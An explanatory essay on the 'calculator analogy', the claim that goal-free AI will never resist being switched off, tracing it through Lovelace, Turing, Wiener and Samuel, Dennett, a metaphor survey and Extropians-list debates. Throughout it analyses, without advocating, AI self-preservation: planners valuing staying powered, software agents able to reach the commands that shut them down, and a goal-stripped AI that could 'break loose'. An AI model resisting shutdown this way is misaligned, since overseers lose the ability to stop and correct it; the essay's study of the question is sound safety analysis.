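# The assumption that tool-like AI is safe, and the comparison with calculators

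## What is the calculator analogy, and what does it claim?

The calculator analogy is an informal argument that an advanced AI would be safe so long as nobody gave it goals. A pocket calculator never resists being switched off, and proponents infer that an advanced AI without goals would not resist either. The argument is a reply to the worry that a capable enough AI might act to keep itself running.

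When someone switches off a calculator halfway through a long sum, the sum is lost. Nothing in the circuit represents the off button or the owner, so the calculator does the arithmetic the same way whether or not someone is about to press the button. Route-planning software that drives a delivery van would most likely also just stop when switched off. But it chooses its actions by comparing where they lead. It predicts how long each road would take, picks the quickest and changes course when a bridge closes. It could in principle include a shutdown in those comparisons, since a van without power delivers no parcels. Much of the dispute over the analogy is about whether this difference matters, and in which machines.

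Written out as steps, the argument goes:

1. Ordinary machines do not resist when people switch them off.
2. They do not resist because they want nothing.
3. An AI wants only what its makers give it.
4. So an AI to which nobody has given goals will not resist.
5. So such an AI is safe.

Much of the early discussion took place among transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Their main forum in the 1990s was the Extropy Institute's Extropians mailing list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). A narrower list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), began in February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) said it preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to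 "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Timelines wiki). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI, 2013).

Step 3 appears almost word for word in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, which Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) posted to the Extropians list on 25 September 2000: "Human-competitive AI has no 'wants' except for those capabilities it is given." Poley's premise was that intelligence is not motivation, so a machine does not start wanting things merely by becoming cleverer. In a message earlier that afternoon, Poley had remarked that nobody feels threatened by a $5 calculator. Neither message mentions an off switch. The five steps are therefore a reconstruction that combines claims people have tended to make separately.

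A more recent essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, states steps 3 and 4 more carefully. It argues that a system can reason, plan and solve problems very well "without having autonomous goals", and that current AI systems apply their intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. This is weaker than saying that the systems have no goals at all. While a system works on a task, it may rank its options by whether they help complete the task, even though a user set it. An AI that books flights on request might have no goal beyond the booking, but even that goal makes step 4 harder to defend for the AI than for a calculator, which has no goals in any sense.

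### What each step depends on

Hardly anyone disputes step 1 for calculators, but we still need to explain why comparing very different machines with ordinary ones persuades people to expect the same of both.

Step 2 is an explanation, and the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. A calculator wants nothing, but it also models nothing, plans nothing and cannot reach its own switch. Because it lacks all of these, we cannot tell from watching calculators which absence explains why they never resist being switched off. Testing the step requires asking why a planning system might avoid being switched off when a calculator does not.

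Step 3 depends on whether survival drives come only from evolution. If they do, a machine that didn't evolve will lack them unless somebody builds them in. If they can also arise as a by-product of something else, then "what its makers give it" must include things the makers never meant to give, and the step is much less reassuring.

For step 4, the main question is whether a system can be highly capable without goals of its own. Yudkowsky (2001) thought it could not, writing in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length treatment of how to build AI whose actions benefit people: "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition." If that is right, step 4 may be true but apply to no AI that anyone will build. There is also a commercial question of whether AI systems stay tools once people build and sell them. More direct evidence comes from what AI systems have done when told they would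 be shut down.

Step 5 depends on whether a machine that never resists can still do serious harm. This question is easy to miss because the argument treats "has no goals", "will not resist" and "is safe" as the same claim. Someone who accepts the first still has to argue for the other two.

### Tools, agents and goals

The word "want" is ambiguous here. Few people would say that a route planner wants to arrive if wanting means feeling a desire, but it plainly does if wanting means picking whichever action leads to arrival. People can therefore agree on every fact about the van and still disagree about step 2, so it helps to have narrower terms that don't imply feelings or consciousness.

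A *tool* does something only when somebody uses it, and leaves the choice of goals and actions to its user. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions because of the results it expects from them. The same software can be either. A route planner that shows three routes on a phone and waits for the driver to pick one is a tool. If it is connected to the steering, it becomes an agent, even though it still ranks the routes in the same way.

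To predict results, a system needs a *world-model*, an internal representation of how the world is and how different actions would change it. *Planning* means comparing the predicted results of possible actions and choosing among them. A *goal* is an outcome that the system represents and uses to rank its options. A *goal-free system* is one described as having no such outcome for ranking its own actions.

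A planner's actions depend as much on its model of the world as on its goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a mind that wants a wet sponge. It will put the sponge in water if it knows that water wets things, but it will set the sponge on fire if it falsely believes that fire makes sponges wet. So knowing what goal somebody has put into a planner is not enough to predict what the planner will do.

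The same chapter has a small worked example of how a planner might score its options. Suppose that taking some action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94. The mind chooses A, and the margin between the two is

23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81.

That margin then passes back to whatever would bring A about. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E acquires a desirability of its own:

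0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29.

The mind values E only because it predicts that E will lead to A, and only as long as A is worth having. If some other change lowers the desirability of A to 19, the margin shrinks to 10.06 and E's score falls to about 8.35. Yudkowsky did not suppose that real minds calculate desirability this precisely; humans have only a rough sense of how likely or how welcome something is. The example shows that a planner can come to value things that appear nowhere in the goal its makers wrote down. This matters for step 3, where "given" could mean the goal alone or the goal together with everything the planner values because of its predictions.

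### The thermostat

Many machines behave as if they had a goal, even though they don't plan. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning when the temperature reaches 74 degrees and the heating when it reaches 72. Together, the two rules steer the house towards 73. On a very hot day the thermostat may fail and the temperature may rise above 75, but the house will still be closer to 73 than it would have been without the thermostat.

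Yudkowsky calls this goal-oriented behaviour, meaning behaviour that steers some part of the world towards a particular state. He reserves the term goal-oriented cognition for a mind that holds one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. The thermostat has a sensor and two rules. It holds no picture of a house at 73 degrees and does not predict what the air conditioning will do, so in the terms used above, its behaviour tends towards a state but it has no goal.

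It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is aiming at a result or merely acting. Yudkowsky imagines an adding machine that encounters the number 62 and adds 5, making 67. That shows very little, since the machine might add 5 to everything. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer will start to suspect that it is aiming for 67, and will predict that it adds 3 to 64. The evidence is that the machine acts differently under different conditions and reaches the same result each time. Activity alone is not enough. Yudkowsky also describes a primitive single-celled blob that swims at random and cannot choose when to start, when to stop or which way to go. Swimming helps such blobs find food and multiply, but they are not aiming at anything.

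An observer who sees the behaviour converge can tell where it tends, but not how the machine gets there. The adding machine might represent 67 and subtract from it each time, or it might contain a fixed list of what to add to what.

*Shutdown resistance* here means any behaviour that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, or makes it less likely, whatever the cause and regardless of motive. Many offices attach a battery backup to their computers. When the mains voltage drops, the unit switches to its battery, much as the thermostat switches on the heating. Somebody who tries to stop the computer by cutting the power at the wall will find it still running. The backup resists shutdown even though it has no goal or world-model, so step 1 is not strictly true. A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that people installed the battery for this purpose and know where its switch is. The worrying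 case is resistance that nobody installed, where it matters a great deal whether the system only follows a rule or can look for new ways to stay on when the usual ones fail.

### Six systems side by side

The table sets a calculator beside five other systems. Its last column asks whether anything inside the system stands for the system's own shutdown.

| System | World-model | Planning | Action in the world | Representation of its own shutdown |
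|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | None | Shows a number | None |
| Thermostat | None, only a temperature reading | None, only two fixed rules | Switches heating and cooling | None |
| Chess program | The board and the rules | Yes, over possible moves | Makes moves in a game | None |
| Route planner that drives a van | Roads, traffic and the van's position | Yes, over possible routes | Moves the van | None, unless its designers include it |
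| Chatbot | Broad but uneven, learned from text | Can compare courses of action in writing | Produces text for a reader | Can describe it in words |
| Software agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files) | As the chatbot, plus what it finds on the computer | Yes, over many steps | Changes files, runs commands, sends messages | Can describe it, and may come across the files or commands that control it |

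Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a difficult case for both sides. It searched through enormous numbers of possible moves. Yudkowsky points out that even a billion moves a second would not be enough to follow every position to a known win or loss, so the program scored positions along the way by counting pieces and checking strategic features. The pieces mattered only as a means to winning. Deep Blue therefore planned, and in the narrow sense it had a goal, yet nobody had to worry that it would resist being unplugged in the middle of a game. This counts against the view that planning towards a goal is enough to produce resistance. It also counts against step 2, because "it wants nothing" is the wrong explanation for Deep Blue's lack of resistance. A better explanation is that the program represented only the chessboard, so its plans could not take the power cable into account.

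A defender of the analogy could respond by proposing to keep shutdown out of the system's world-model. That is easy with a chess program and fairly easy with a route planner, whose designers decide what goes on the map. It is much harder with a chatbot, which learns from a vast body of human writing, including some about switching computers off. An ordinary chatbot can do little with this knowledge except write about it. The software agent may run on the same language model, but it can also open files and stop programs, which on some computers may include the program due to shut it down.

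## Why does the comparison with ordinary machines persuade people?

Nearly all the machines people know stop when somebody switches them off. Most people have also heard that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. The calculator analogy therefore seems like common sense, and it is partly right.

### Experience with appliances

Someone who has used lamps, kettles and computers for forty years has probably switched machines off tens of thousands of times, and nearly every time the machine stopped. When it didn't, the cause was a stuck switch or a frozen program, and nobody concluded that the machine wanted to stay on.

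People's experience with appliances is real evidence that machines don't resist being turned off, but it comes from a selected sample. Manufacturers test their switches and withdraw appliances that fail to turn off, so the experience partly reflects careful engineering. People also explain away the exceptions. A word processor with an unsaved document can hold up a computer's shutdown until somebody chooses whether to save it. That delay is shutdown resistance in the broad sense, but few users would call it that, because they know a programmer added the prompt for their benefit. If a machine keeps running for no such reason, they call it a fault. Because people treat every exception as a feature or a fault, hardly anything an appliance does can count against their belief that machines don't resist.

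Experience with ordinary machines also supports the belief that machines don't want anything. *The Mind in the Machine*, an essay in Time, describes how a computer tilted the Apollo landing craft almost upright so that Armstrong and Aldrin could see the moon's surface. It argues that people reached the moon because they desired to, that a machine is "merely a means", and that a computer can neither simulate nor experience desire. It therefore concludes that whether machines should think is a practical question rather than a moral one, and that they should think as much as they can, but it doesn't consider what a thinking machine might do.

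### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

The maxim that computers do only what people program them to do is usually traced to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. The last of them, Note G, begins by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers (*Ada Lovelace*, 2012). Lovelace then wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" (Libarynth, *The Analytical Engine*). She saw its job as helping people make use of what they already knew.

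Lovelace thought the engine was more than a calculator. In Note E, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints, she called it an error to suppose that the engine's processes must be arithmetical because its results are numbers. The engine could handle quantities as if they were letters or any other general symbols, and could switch from one process to another when a specified condition arose. In Note G, she claimed that it could not discover truths that nobody knew how to direct it to. Later users of the maxim turned this limit on originality into a different claim, that the machine will obey.

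Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lady Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He noted that the evidence available to her gave no reason to expect originality from machines, but did not show that no machine could have it. One version of the objection is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing replied that the same doubt applies to people, whose original work may have grown from what they were taught. Another version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he rarely worked out in full what to expect of them. He thought this objection rested on the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can therefore know every instruction in a program and still not know what it will do.

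Later in the paper, Turing compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could be like the large pile, so that one idea would set off many more, though he did not offer the comparison as proof. He also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child, and expected that its teacher would mostly not know what was going on inside it.

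Turing's reply undermines the belief that programmers can foresee everything their machines do. It is a much weaker objection to the belief that machines will stop when told to, because someone can still stop a program that prints a surprising answer by cutting the power.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later the maxim was the subject of an exchange in the journal *Science*, this time mainly about control of machines. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a 1949 newspaper article that never ran, he had warned that each degree of independence given to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Vice).

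Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected a further claim that people often read into it, that a machine's operation must be "at any time open to human interference". His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews the games it has played, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and then uses those. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that these programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

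Wiener accepted that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually. But a fast machine may finish its task before they do, so they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not resist being shut down, and its off switch works throughout, but the owner does not know in time that he needs to use it.

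Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the same sentence and includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel held that the intentions machines seem to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

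The two men were arguing about the same kind of program and mostly agreed about how it worked, but they disagreed about what counts as putting something in. If everything that follows from the instructions and the data counts, the maxim is true of every computer, including one that resisted shutdown, so it offers no reassurance. The maxim would be reassuring if only what the programmer foresaw counted, but then the checkers program is a counterexample, because Samuel had not foreseen the weights it used to beat him. The maxim persuades people partly because they accept it in the first sense, which is true, and then rely on it in the second.

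Suppose the delivery van's software acted to keep the power on so that the van could finish its round. On Samuel's account, this would be a subsidiary intention that ultimately belonged to the programmer. That might settle who is to blame, but it gives no reason to think the van would stop.

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, also reported Samuel's argument that people would remain superior to machines. Samuel expected machines to rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines one day, but only after people had shown them how, which takes more understanding than the machines will have. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Researchers were already building devices whose connections grew stronger with success, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise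 letters and numbers. Samuel put the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Today's language models descend from work on the Perceptron, though they are not copies of the brain. Their developers write the training procedure, which then sets the strengths of the connections without a programmer choosing each one. Samuel's argument that people must first show a machine how to proceed is weakest for such systems.

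Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early AI researchers whom Burck also interviewed, accepted the part of Samuel's dilemma that Samuel thought absurd. They held that genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterwards, so people are no less determined than computers. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, called the maxim a false belief that confuses form with content. A programmer must follow a language's grammar exactly, but the ideas in the program need not be equally exact. By the 1990s the maxim was familiar enough for Eugene Leitl to mock it among transhumanists.

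Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified". He quoted with approval a 1952 passage in which Wiener had written that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity given material form, not in any independent will. The two had therefore once been closer on whether machines have a will than their exchange suggests. Wiener's later argument did not depend on machines having a will, since the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without one.

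### Predicting a calculator and predicting a person

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, first in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He called them stances. In the *physical stance*, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, and predict that a dropped calculator will fall. In the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended, so we can expect a calculator to show 56 for 7 × 8 without knowing anything about its circuits. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. This is how we predict that a colleague who wants to catch the 5.15 train will leave the office at five.

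For appliances, the design stance is quick and nearly always right. We expect the off button to turn the machine off because it was designed to. To predict whether a person will stop, we ask what they want and what they would lose by stopping. Someone who thinks of an AI system as a machine will therefore expect it to stop, while someone who thinks of it as a mind may expect it to resist. Both make their prediction before learning anything about the system itself.

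Dennett's favourite example falls between the two. A good chess program is too complicated for even its designers to predict its moves from the design, so an opponent does better to ask which move would help the program win. The opponent can do this without believing that the program feels anything. In another essay, Dennett repeated one programmer's complaint that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contained that rule. The tendency came from many other parts working together, and nobody had intended it.

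Whether the intentional stance predicts resistance depends on what the system represents and what it is trying to bring about. Deep Blue represented only a chessboard, so the stance gives no reason to expect resistance from it. Adding a human fear of death to the prediction is anthropomorphism, and some scientists would add that such fears come from evolution, which machines have not been through. But it is also a mistake to keep relying on the design stance after it has stopped predicting what a system does.

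### What people compare AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, the largest recent study of these comparisons, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no single dominant picture of AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to complete the phrase "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. They removed unusable answers and sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, using clustering software and their own judgement.

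| What participants compared AI to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool, including calculators, engines and appliances | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Genie or other mystical being | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| Animal | 2% |
| God | 1% |

"Tool" was among the most common answers, but about nine in ten people chose something else. One participant compared AI to a very smart scientific calculator with internet access, because it still needs input and its output may need adjusting. That participant was talking about getting good answers, not about switching the machine off. Other answers did express fear of harm, such as one that compared AI to a tame wolf.

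Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this measure, human-like descriptions rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common and comparisons to a computer became less common, while the share choosing "tool" did not change significantly. The score reflects how people talk, and someone can call AI a friend without believing that it has a mind. The participants were describing the AI of 2023 and 2024, which most of them would have known as chatbots and image generators.

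The researchers then looked at what predicted trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation between people. Adding the metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the measures of warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. The metaphors that best predicted attitudes were "god" and "brain", which were linked to more trust, and "thief", linked to less, but "tool" was not among them.

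Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. They worry that people rely too much on systems that seem warm and human, and they recommend the word "tool" to make people more careful. In the calculator analogy, the same word is meant to make people less worried. These uses are compatible, since a person can doubt a machine's answers and still be sure it will stop, but they show that "tool" does not always mean the same thing about safety.

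The study measured trust and willingness to use AI, but did not ask participants whether AI might resist shutdown or cause serious harm, so it does not test whether seeing AI as a tool leads people to think it is safe. It also surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show that a metaphor changes anyone's attitude. Metaphors can change attitudes in other areas. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a beast. A similar experiment could describe the same AI system as a tool to half its participants and as an agent to the other half, then ask both groups how likely it is to resist being switched off.

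### How much calculators can tell us

The comparison could be good evidence even if it persuades people for poor reasons. One way to check is to compare two rules. The *broad rule* is that no machine resists being switched off, apart from those built to keep running, such as battery backups. The *narrow rule* is that machines resist only if they model their own shutdown and plan around it.

Suppose somebody switches off a calculator and it stops. By Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change our confidence, the odds between the two rules become

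new odds = old odds × P(it stops | broad rule) ÷ P(it stops | narrow rule).

Both the broad rule and the narrow rule imply that the calculator will stop, the narrow one because a calculator models nothing. The probability that it stops is therefore 1 under either rule. The ratio of these probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, is also 1, so seeing the calculator stop doesn't change the odds between the rules. Someone who starts out thinking the broad rule nine times as likely as the narrow one should still think so after a million calculators. Kettles, thermostats and chess programs don't change the odds either, because none of them represents its own shutdown.

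Calculators do count against the idea that any electronic machine might resist being switched off. If the chance of resistance were one in a thousand each time, the probability of a million shutdowns in a row without resistance would be 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than 1 in 10^434. Ordinary machines are therefore excellent evidence that circuitry and arithmetic do not by themselves produce resistance. This should reassure anyone who fears that a computer will start to want things merely because it calculates quickly.

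To decide between the broad and narrow rules, we need to look at machines that make plans and model their own shutdown. Suppose such a machine would resist shutdown in one test out of five if the narrow rule were true. Each test in which it stops then multiplies the odds in favour of the broad rule by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Ten independent tests without resistance would multiply the odds by 1.25^10, or about 9.3, raising odds of 9 to 1 to about 84 to 1. Ten such tests would therefore support the analogy more than observing a million calculators would. But a single clear case of resistance that nobody had built in would refute the broad rule.

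The defender can reasonably reply that for any rule that fits all the evidence so far, somebody can invent a rival that fits it equally well and differs only in cases nobody has seen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example was "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the likelihood ratio is 1 here too, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. We prefer the simpler rule. By the same reasoning, the defender says, "no machine resists" deserves a higher prior (more confidence before the new evidence comes in), and anyone who posits a new kind of machine has to show that it exists.

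This reply justifies some initial confidence in the broad rule. But that confidence comes from the preference for simplicity, and more examples of calculators do not strengthen it. Also, while "grue" depends on an arbitrary date, the narrow rule depends on whether a machine can take its own shutdown into account, which could plausibly affect its behaviour. Wiener made a similar point in 1960 when he argued that people could not apply to thinking machines the assumptions they had formed about machines that supplied only power.

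Planning machines already exist, so the burden on critics of the analogy is to explain why planning would lead to resistance. Until they do, a defender can fairly remain unconvinced. But a decision to rely on a new kind of machine requires evidence about that machine. An aircraft maker, for example, cannot get a new kind of wing certified by citing the safety record of older wings.

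## What did transhumanists say about AI without goals before 2001?

Members of the Extropians list argued for years about whether an AI would want anything its programmers had not given it. They had no such machine to test, so they reasoned from evolution, logic and their experience of programming. Most of them were also eager to see such machines built. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as futurists, centred in California, who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible.

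Yudkowsky took part in most of these arguments, years before he became known for warning about AI. At the end of 1996, in a thread called "Goal-based AI", he defended his advice to "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose".

### The Prime Directive

Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design for a self-improving AI, in a message of 7 September titled *SITE*. One part of the design was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have three built-in laws: they must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky wanted nothing like these laws in a real AI. His directive was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." By an arbitrary goal he meant one the AI has only because its programmers imposed it at the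 start. He called such goals *coercions* and thought they would drive an AI insane.

The Australian novelist Damien Broderick called this a "really silly instruction" in *AI Prime Directive* (1998), and added that nobody, least of all Asimov, had ever taken the Three Laws seriously. Yudkowsky replied that he heard about them all the time, and now had to worry about investors and managers who thought AIs needed coercions. He complained that stories about mad robots never suggest that the coercions drove the robots mad. Broderick then asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky quoted this question on 12 September and said that designers should try anyway. He also offered a blunter version of the directive: "No damn coercions and no damn lies". He thought designers should check the AI's reasoning about goals, tell it that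 it could be wrong, and otherwise let it make up its own mind.

Two days later Michael Lorrey suggested one rule after all, that the AI should always choose what best served its own long-term rational self-interest. He expected this to coincide with what did least harm to others. Yudkowsky called the rule "Exactly wrong" because it was a human moral prejudice that the AI could not have reached by logic alone. His objection was not that the rule would give the AI an obvious reason to keep itself running. He wanted no basic rules, whether to serve people, itself or even the truth. Lorrey answered that an AI without at least one primary goal would be useless, the equivalent of a "trust fund baby". Yudkowsky replied that the goal "doesn't have to be forced on it by the programmer".

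### Rob Harris and the AI that wants nothing

On 15 September, Rob Harris asked why everyone assumed that an AI would behave like a human and need directives to keep it in check. He wrote that if programmers did not make it "want or need anything", it "won't do anything spontaneously", and that they only had to leave out any instruction to take over the world.

Yudkowsky quoted this and answered, "Yes! Exactly!" He agreed that the urges to rebel and dominate came from evolution and would not appear in a machine by themselves. But he pointed out "one minor consequence", which was that an AI built so that "making any choice requires a goal" would do nothing without one, not even think. If its designers made it do something automatically, they would in effect have given it a goal. He concluded that the AI needed at least one goal from the start, and that it had to be one the AI could reconsider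 and could have come up with on its own. About an hour later, Harris sent the whole reply back to the list with the comment "wahey! I'm on a roll", so he seems to have read only the agreement.

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only for a machine that chooses every step. A calculator makes no choices, yet it gives an answer when someone presses its keys. Harris had written about what an AI would do spontaneously, while Yudkowsky wrote about whether it would do anything at all. A tool does nothing spontaneously but is useful when someone uses it. Neither discussed that possibility in the exchange.

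Harris came back to the subject in November 1999, when somebody proposed hard-wiring Asimov's laws into any AI with motives. Harris (1999) replied that the builder of a system has to tell it what to do, and that no machine starts out doing everything and then needs restraining. He also imagined a program that had evolved a motive to survive, and wrote that it would survive "Until I pull the plug."

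This is one of the few places in these exchanges where anyone mentions switching a machine off, and it concerns a program that has the goal of staying on. Harris was confident because he assumed that the program could not prevent anyone from unplugging it. This is a weaker reason for confidence than the one in the calculator analogy, because it holds only as long as the program has no means of interfering.

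### From no goal to a goal

Yudkowsky had said that programmers must not impose goals on an AI, but also that an AI without a goal would do nothing. He designed the *interim goal system*, part of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to solve this problem by having the AI reason its way to a goal. The design also suited his view that nobody yet knew what was objectively right. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, had attacked that view in December 1998, pointing out that people do know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If he was right, programmers could give an AI something better than an arbitrary goal.

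In February 1999 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that advanced AIs would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and said that he had a formal result to prove it. Bostrom replied, "What?!?" On 24 February Yudkowsky quoted both remarks and set out the reasoning for a system that starts as a blank slate. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

1. The system considers two propositions. P is that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and not-P is that every goal has a value of zero. It gives P an unknown probability *p*, so not-P has a probability of 1 − *p*.
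2. It compares two actions, A and B. If not-P is true, nothing matters and neither action is better than the other. So the expected advantage of A over B is *p* × (its advantage if P is true) + (1 − *p*) × 0.
3. The value of *p* changes the size of this advantage but not which action comes out ahead. If A is better by 10 when P is true, its expected advantage is 9 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.01, and the system chooses A both times. It can therefore act as if some goal G has value without believing that one does.
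4. G is still blank, but a system that can reason about goals in general will have rules such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". When it applies that rule to G, it has its first definite goal, which is to think about G.

The third step is sound, because a possibility in which nothing matters cannot affect a choice. The fourth is weaker, because G might have positive or negative value, and every goal the system can imagine has an opposite. With no evidence either way, the reasons to pursue a goal cancel the reasons to prevent it. This problem doesn't apply to thinking, since finding out what G is would help in either case. Becoming more intelligent would also help, and in *Coding a Transhuman AI* Yudkowsky had tied G to how much more useful a superintelligence would be than existing minds. By the same logic, a system still waiting to learn what G is would have some reason to stay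 switched on, though Yudkowsky did not mention this in his message.

The system in Yudkowsky's derivation also doesn't start out entirely blank. It already follows a rule to take whichever action has the highest expected value, and without that rule it would do nothing. A calculator has no such rule, so it would go on adding even if somebody stored P and not-P in its memory. If the derivation works, it shows that an agent built without a goal may acquire one, but it gives no reason to think that a machine that is not an agent would do the same.

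In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999) also objected that P and not-P did not cover every case, because a goal might have value to the agent and to nobody else. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the old text was out of date. He said the AI needed to assume only that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked.

Yudkowsky's account of the AI's starting point also shifted. In September 1998 he told Harris that the AI needed a goal in its initial state. Two years later he recalled his argument as showing that programmers did not need to supply any initial goals to get the AI running. By then, however, he thought they could give it default goals in case life turned out to have no meaning, which was a first step towards the Friendly AI writings of 2001.

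### The dispute with Nick Bostrom

Bostrom's side of the argument began with the wording of an FAQ. Another list member, Billy Brown, had objected that giving an AI a fixed moral code was a form of mind control. Bostrom answered that the AI should be free to think about morality and even to change its fundamental values. He argued that if those values included respect for human rights, people would have nothing to fear, because the AI would not want to change them. In another message later that day, he added that a thorough knowledge of human morality could not replace such values: "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there."

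Brown doubted that such values would stay the same. An AI told that harming humans is wrong might extend the rule to all living things, decide that killing cows is murder and blow up McDonald's to save them. Bostrom thought designers could easily avoid this by also giving the AI a desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. When Brown predicted that the AI would one day improve its own goal system, Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?"

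The next morning Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs with nearly identical designs. One, which he named after Bostrom, starts with a goal that Yudkowsky chose, maximising joy, and has no justification for it. The other has an interim goal system, so it infers its goals from other things it knows. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", and at first they make the same choices.

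Then each AI redesigns itself to store decisions more flexibly. That day Yudkowsky had come to think that an AI might not need a goal system at all, and that a goal was just a way to *cache* decisions, or store a piece of reasoning so that the AI need not repeat it in every situation. The AI with interim goals might fail to think the change through, lose its goals and shut down. If it does think it through, it first translates its goals into the new scheme, which it can do because it knows the reasons behind them. The joy-maximiser has no such reasons for its goal. It might keep its clumsy old system, or dismiss its goal as the product of a bad algorithm and "break loose".

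Harris would have predicted that an AI would stop once it lost its goals. But the joy-maximiser could lose its goal and carry on, following whatever other orders its programmers had left in it, until it put together new goals from its general knowledge. If that is possible, deleting the main goal of a capable system might not make it inert. The story is weak evidence, though, because Yudkowsky chose both designs and decided how each would fail. He conceded that any competent designer would have made either AI ask for advice before it changed its goals.

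Bostrom's question about standards also applies here. An AI that wants joy would presumably judge a redesign by how much joy it led to, so it would reject one that discarded that goal. On 28 February Bostrom told Brown that new decision-making machinery did not count as a change in fundamental values. Yudkowsky accepted something similar in March, when he drafted precautions for an AI. He wrote that the AI should let a human review any tampering with its goals, since a small error could grow "because you won't want to change it back".

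In February, though, Yudkowsky argued that people switch fundamental values all the time, such as when they change religion. He said his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to bringing about the Singularity (the arrival of intelligence greater than human), and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that "do what is right" was close to vacuous, and that what people call their fundamental values is often more like official policy than what really drives them. He said fundamental values could change, as they do at puberty, but seldom by rational choice.

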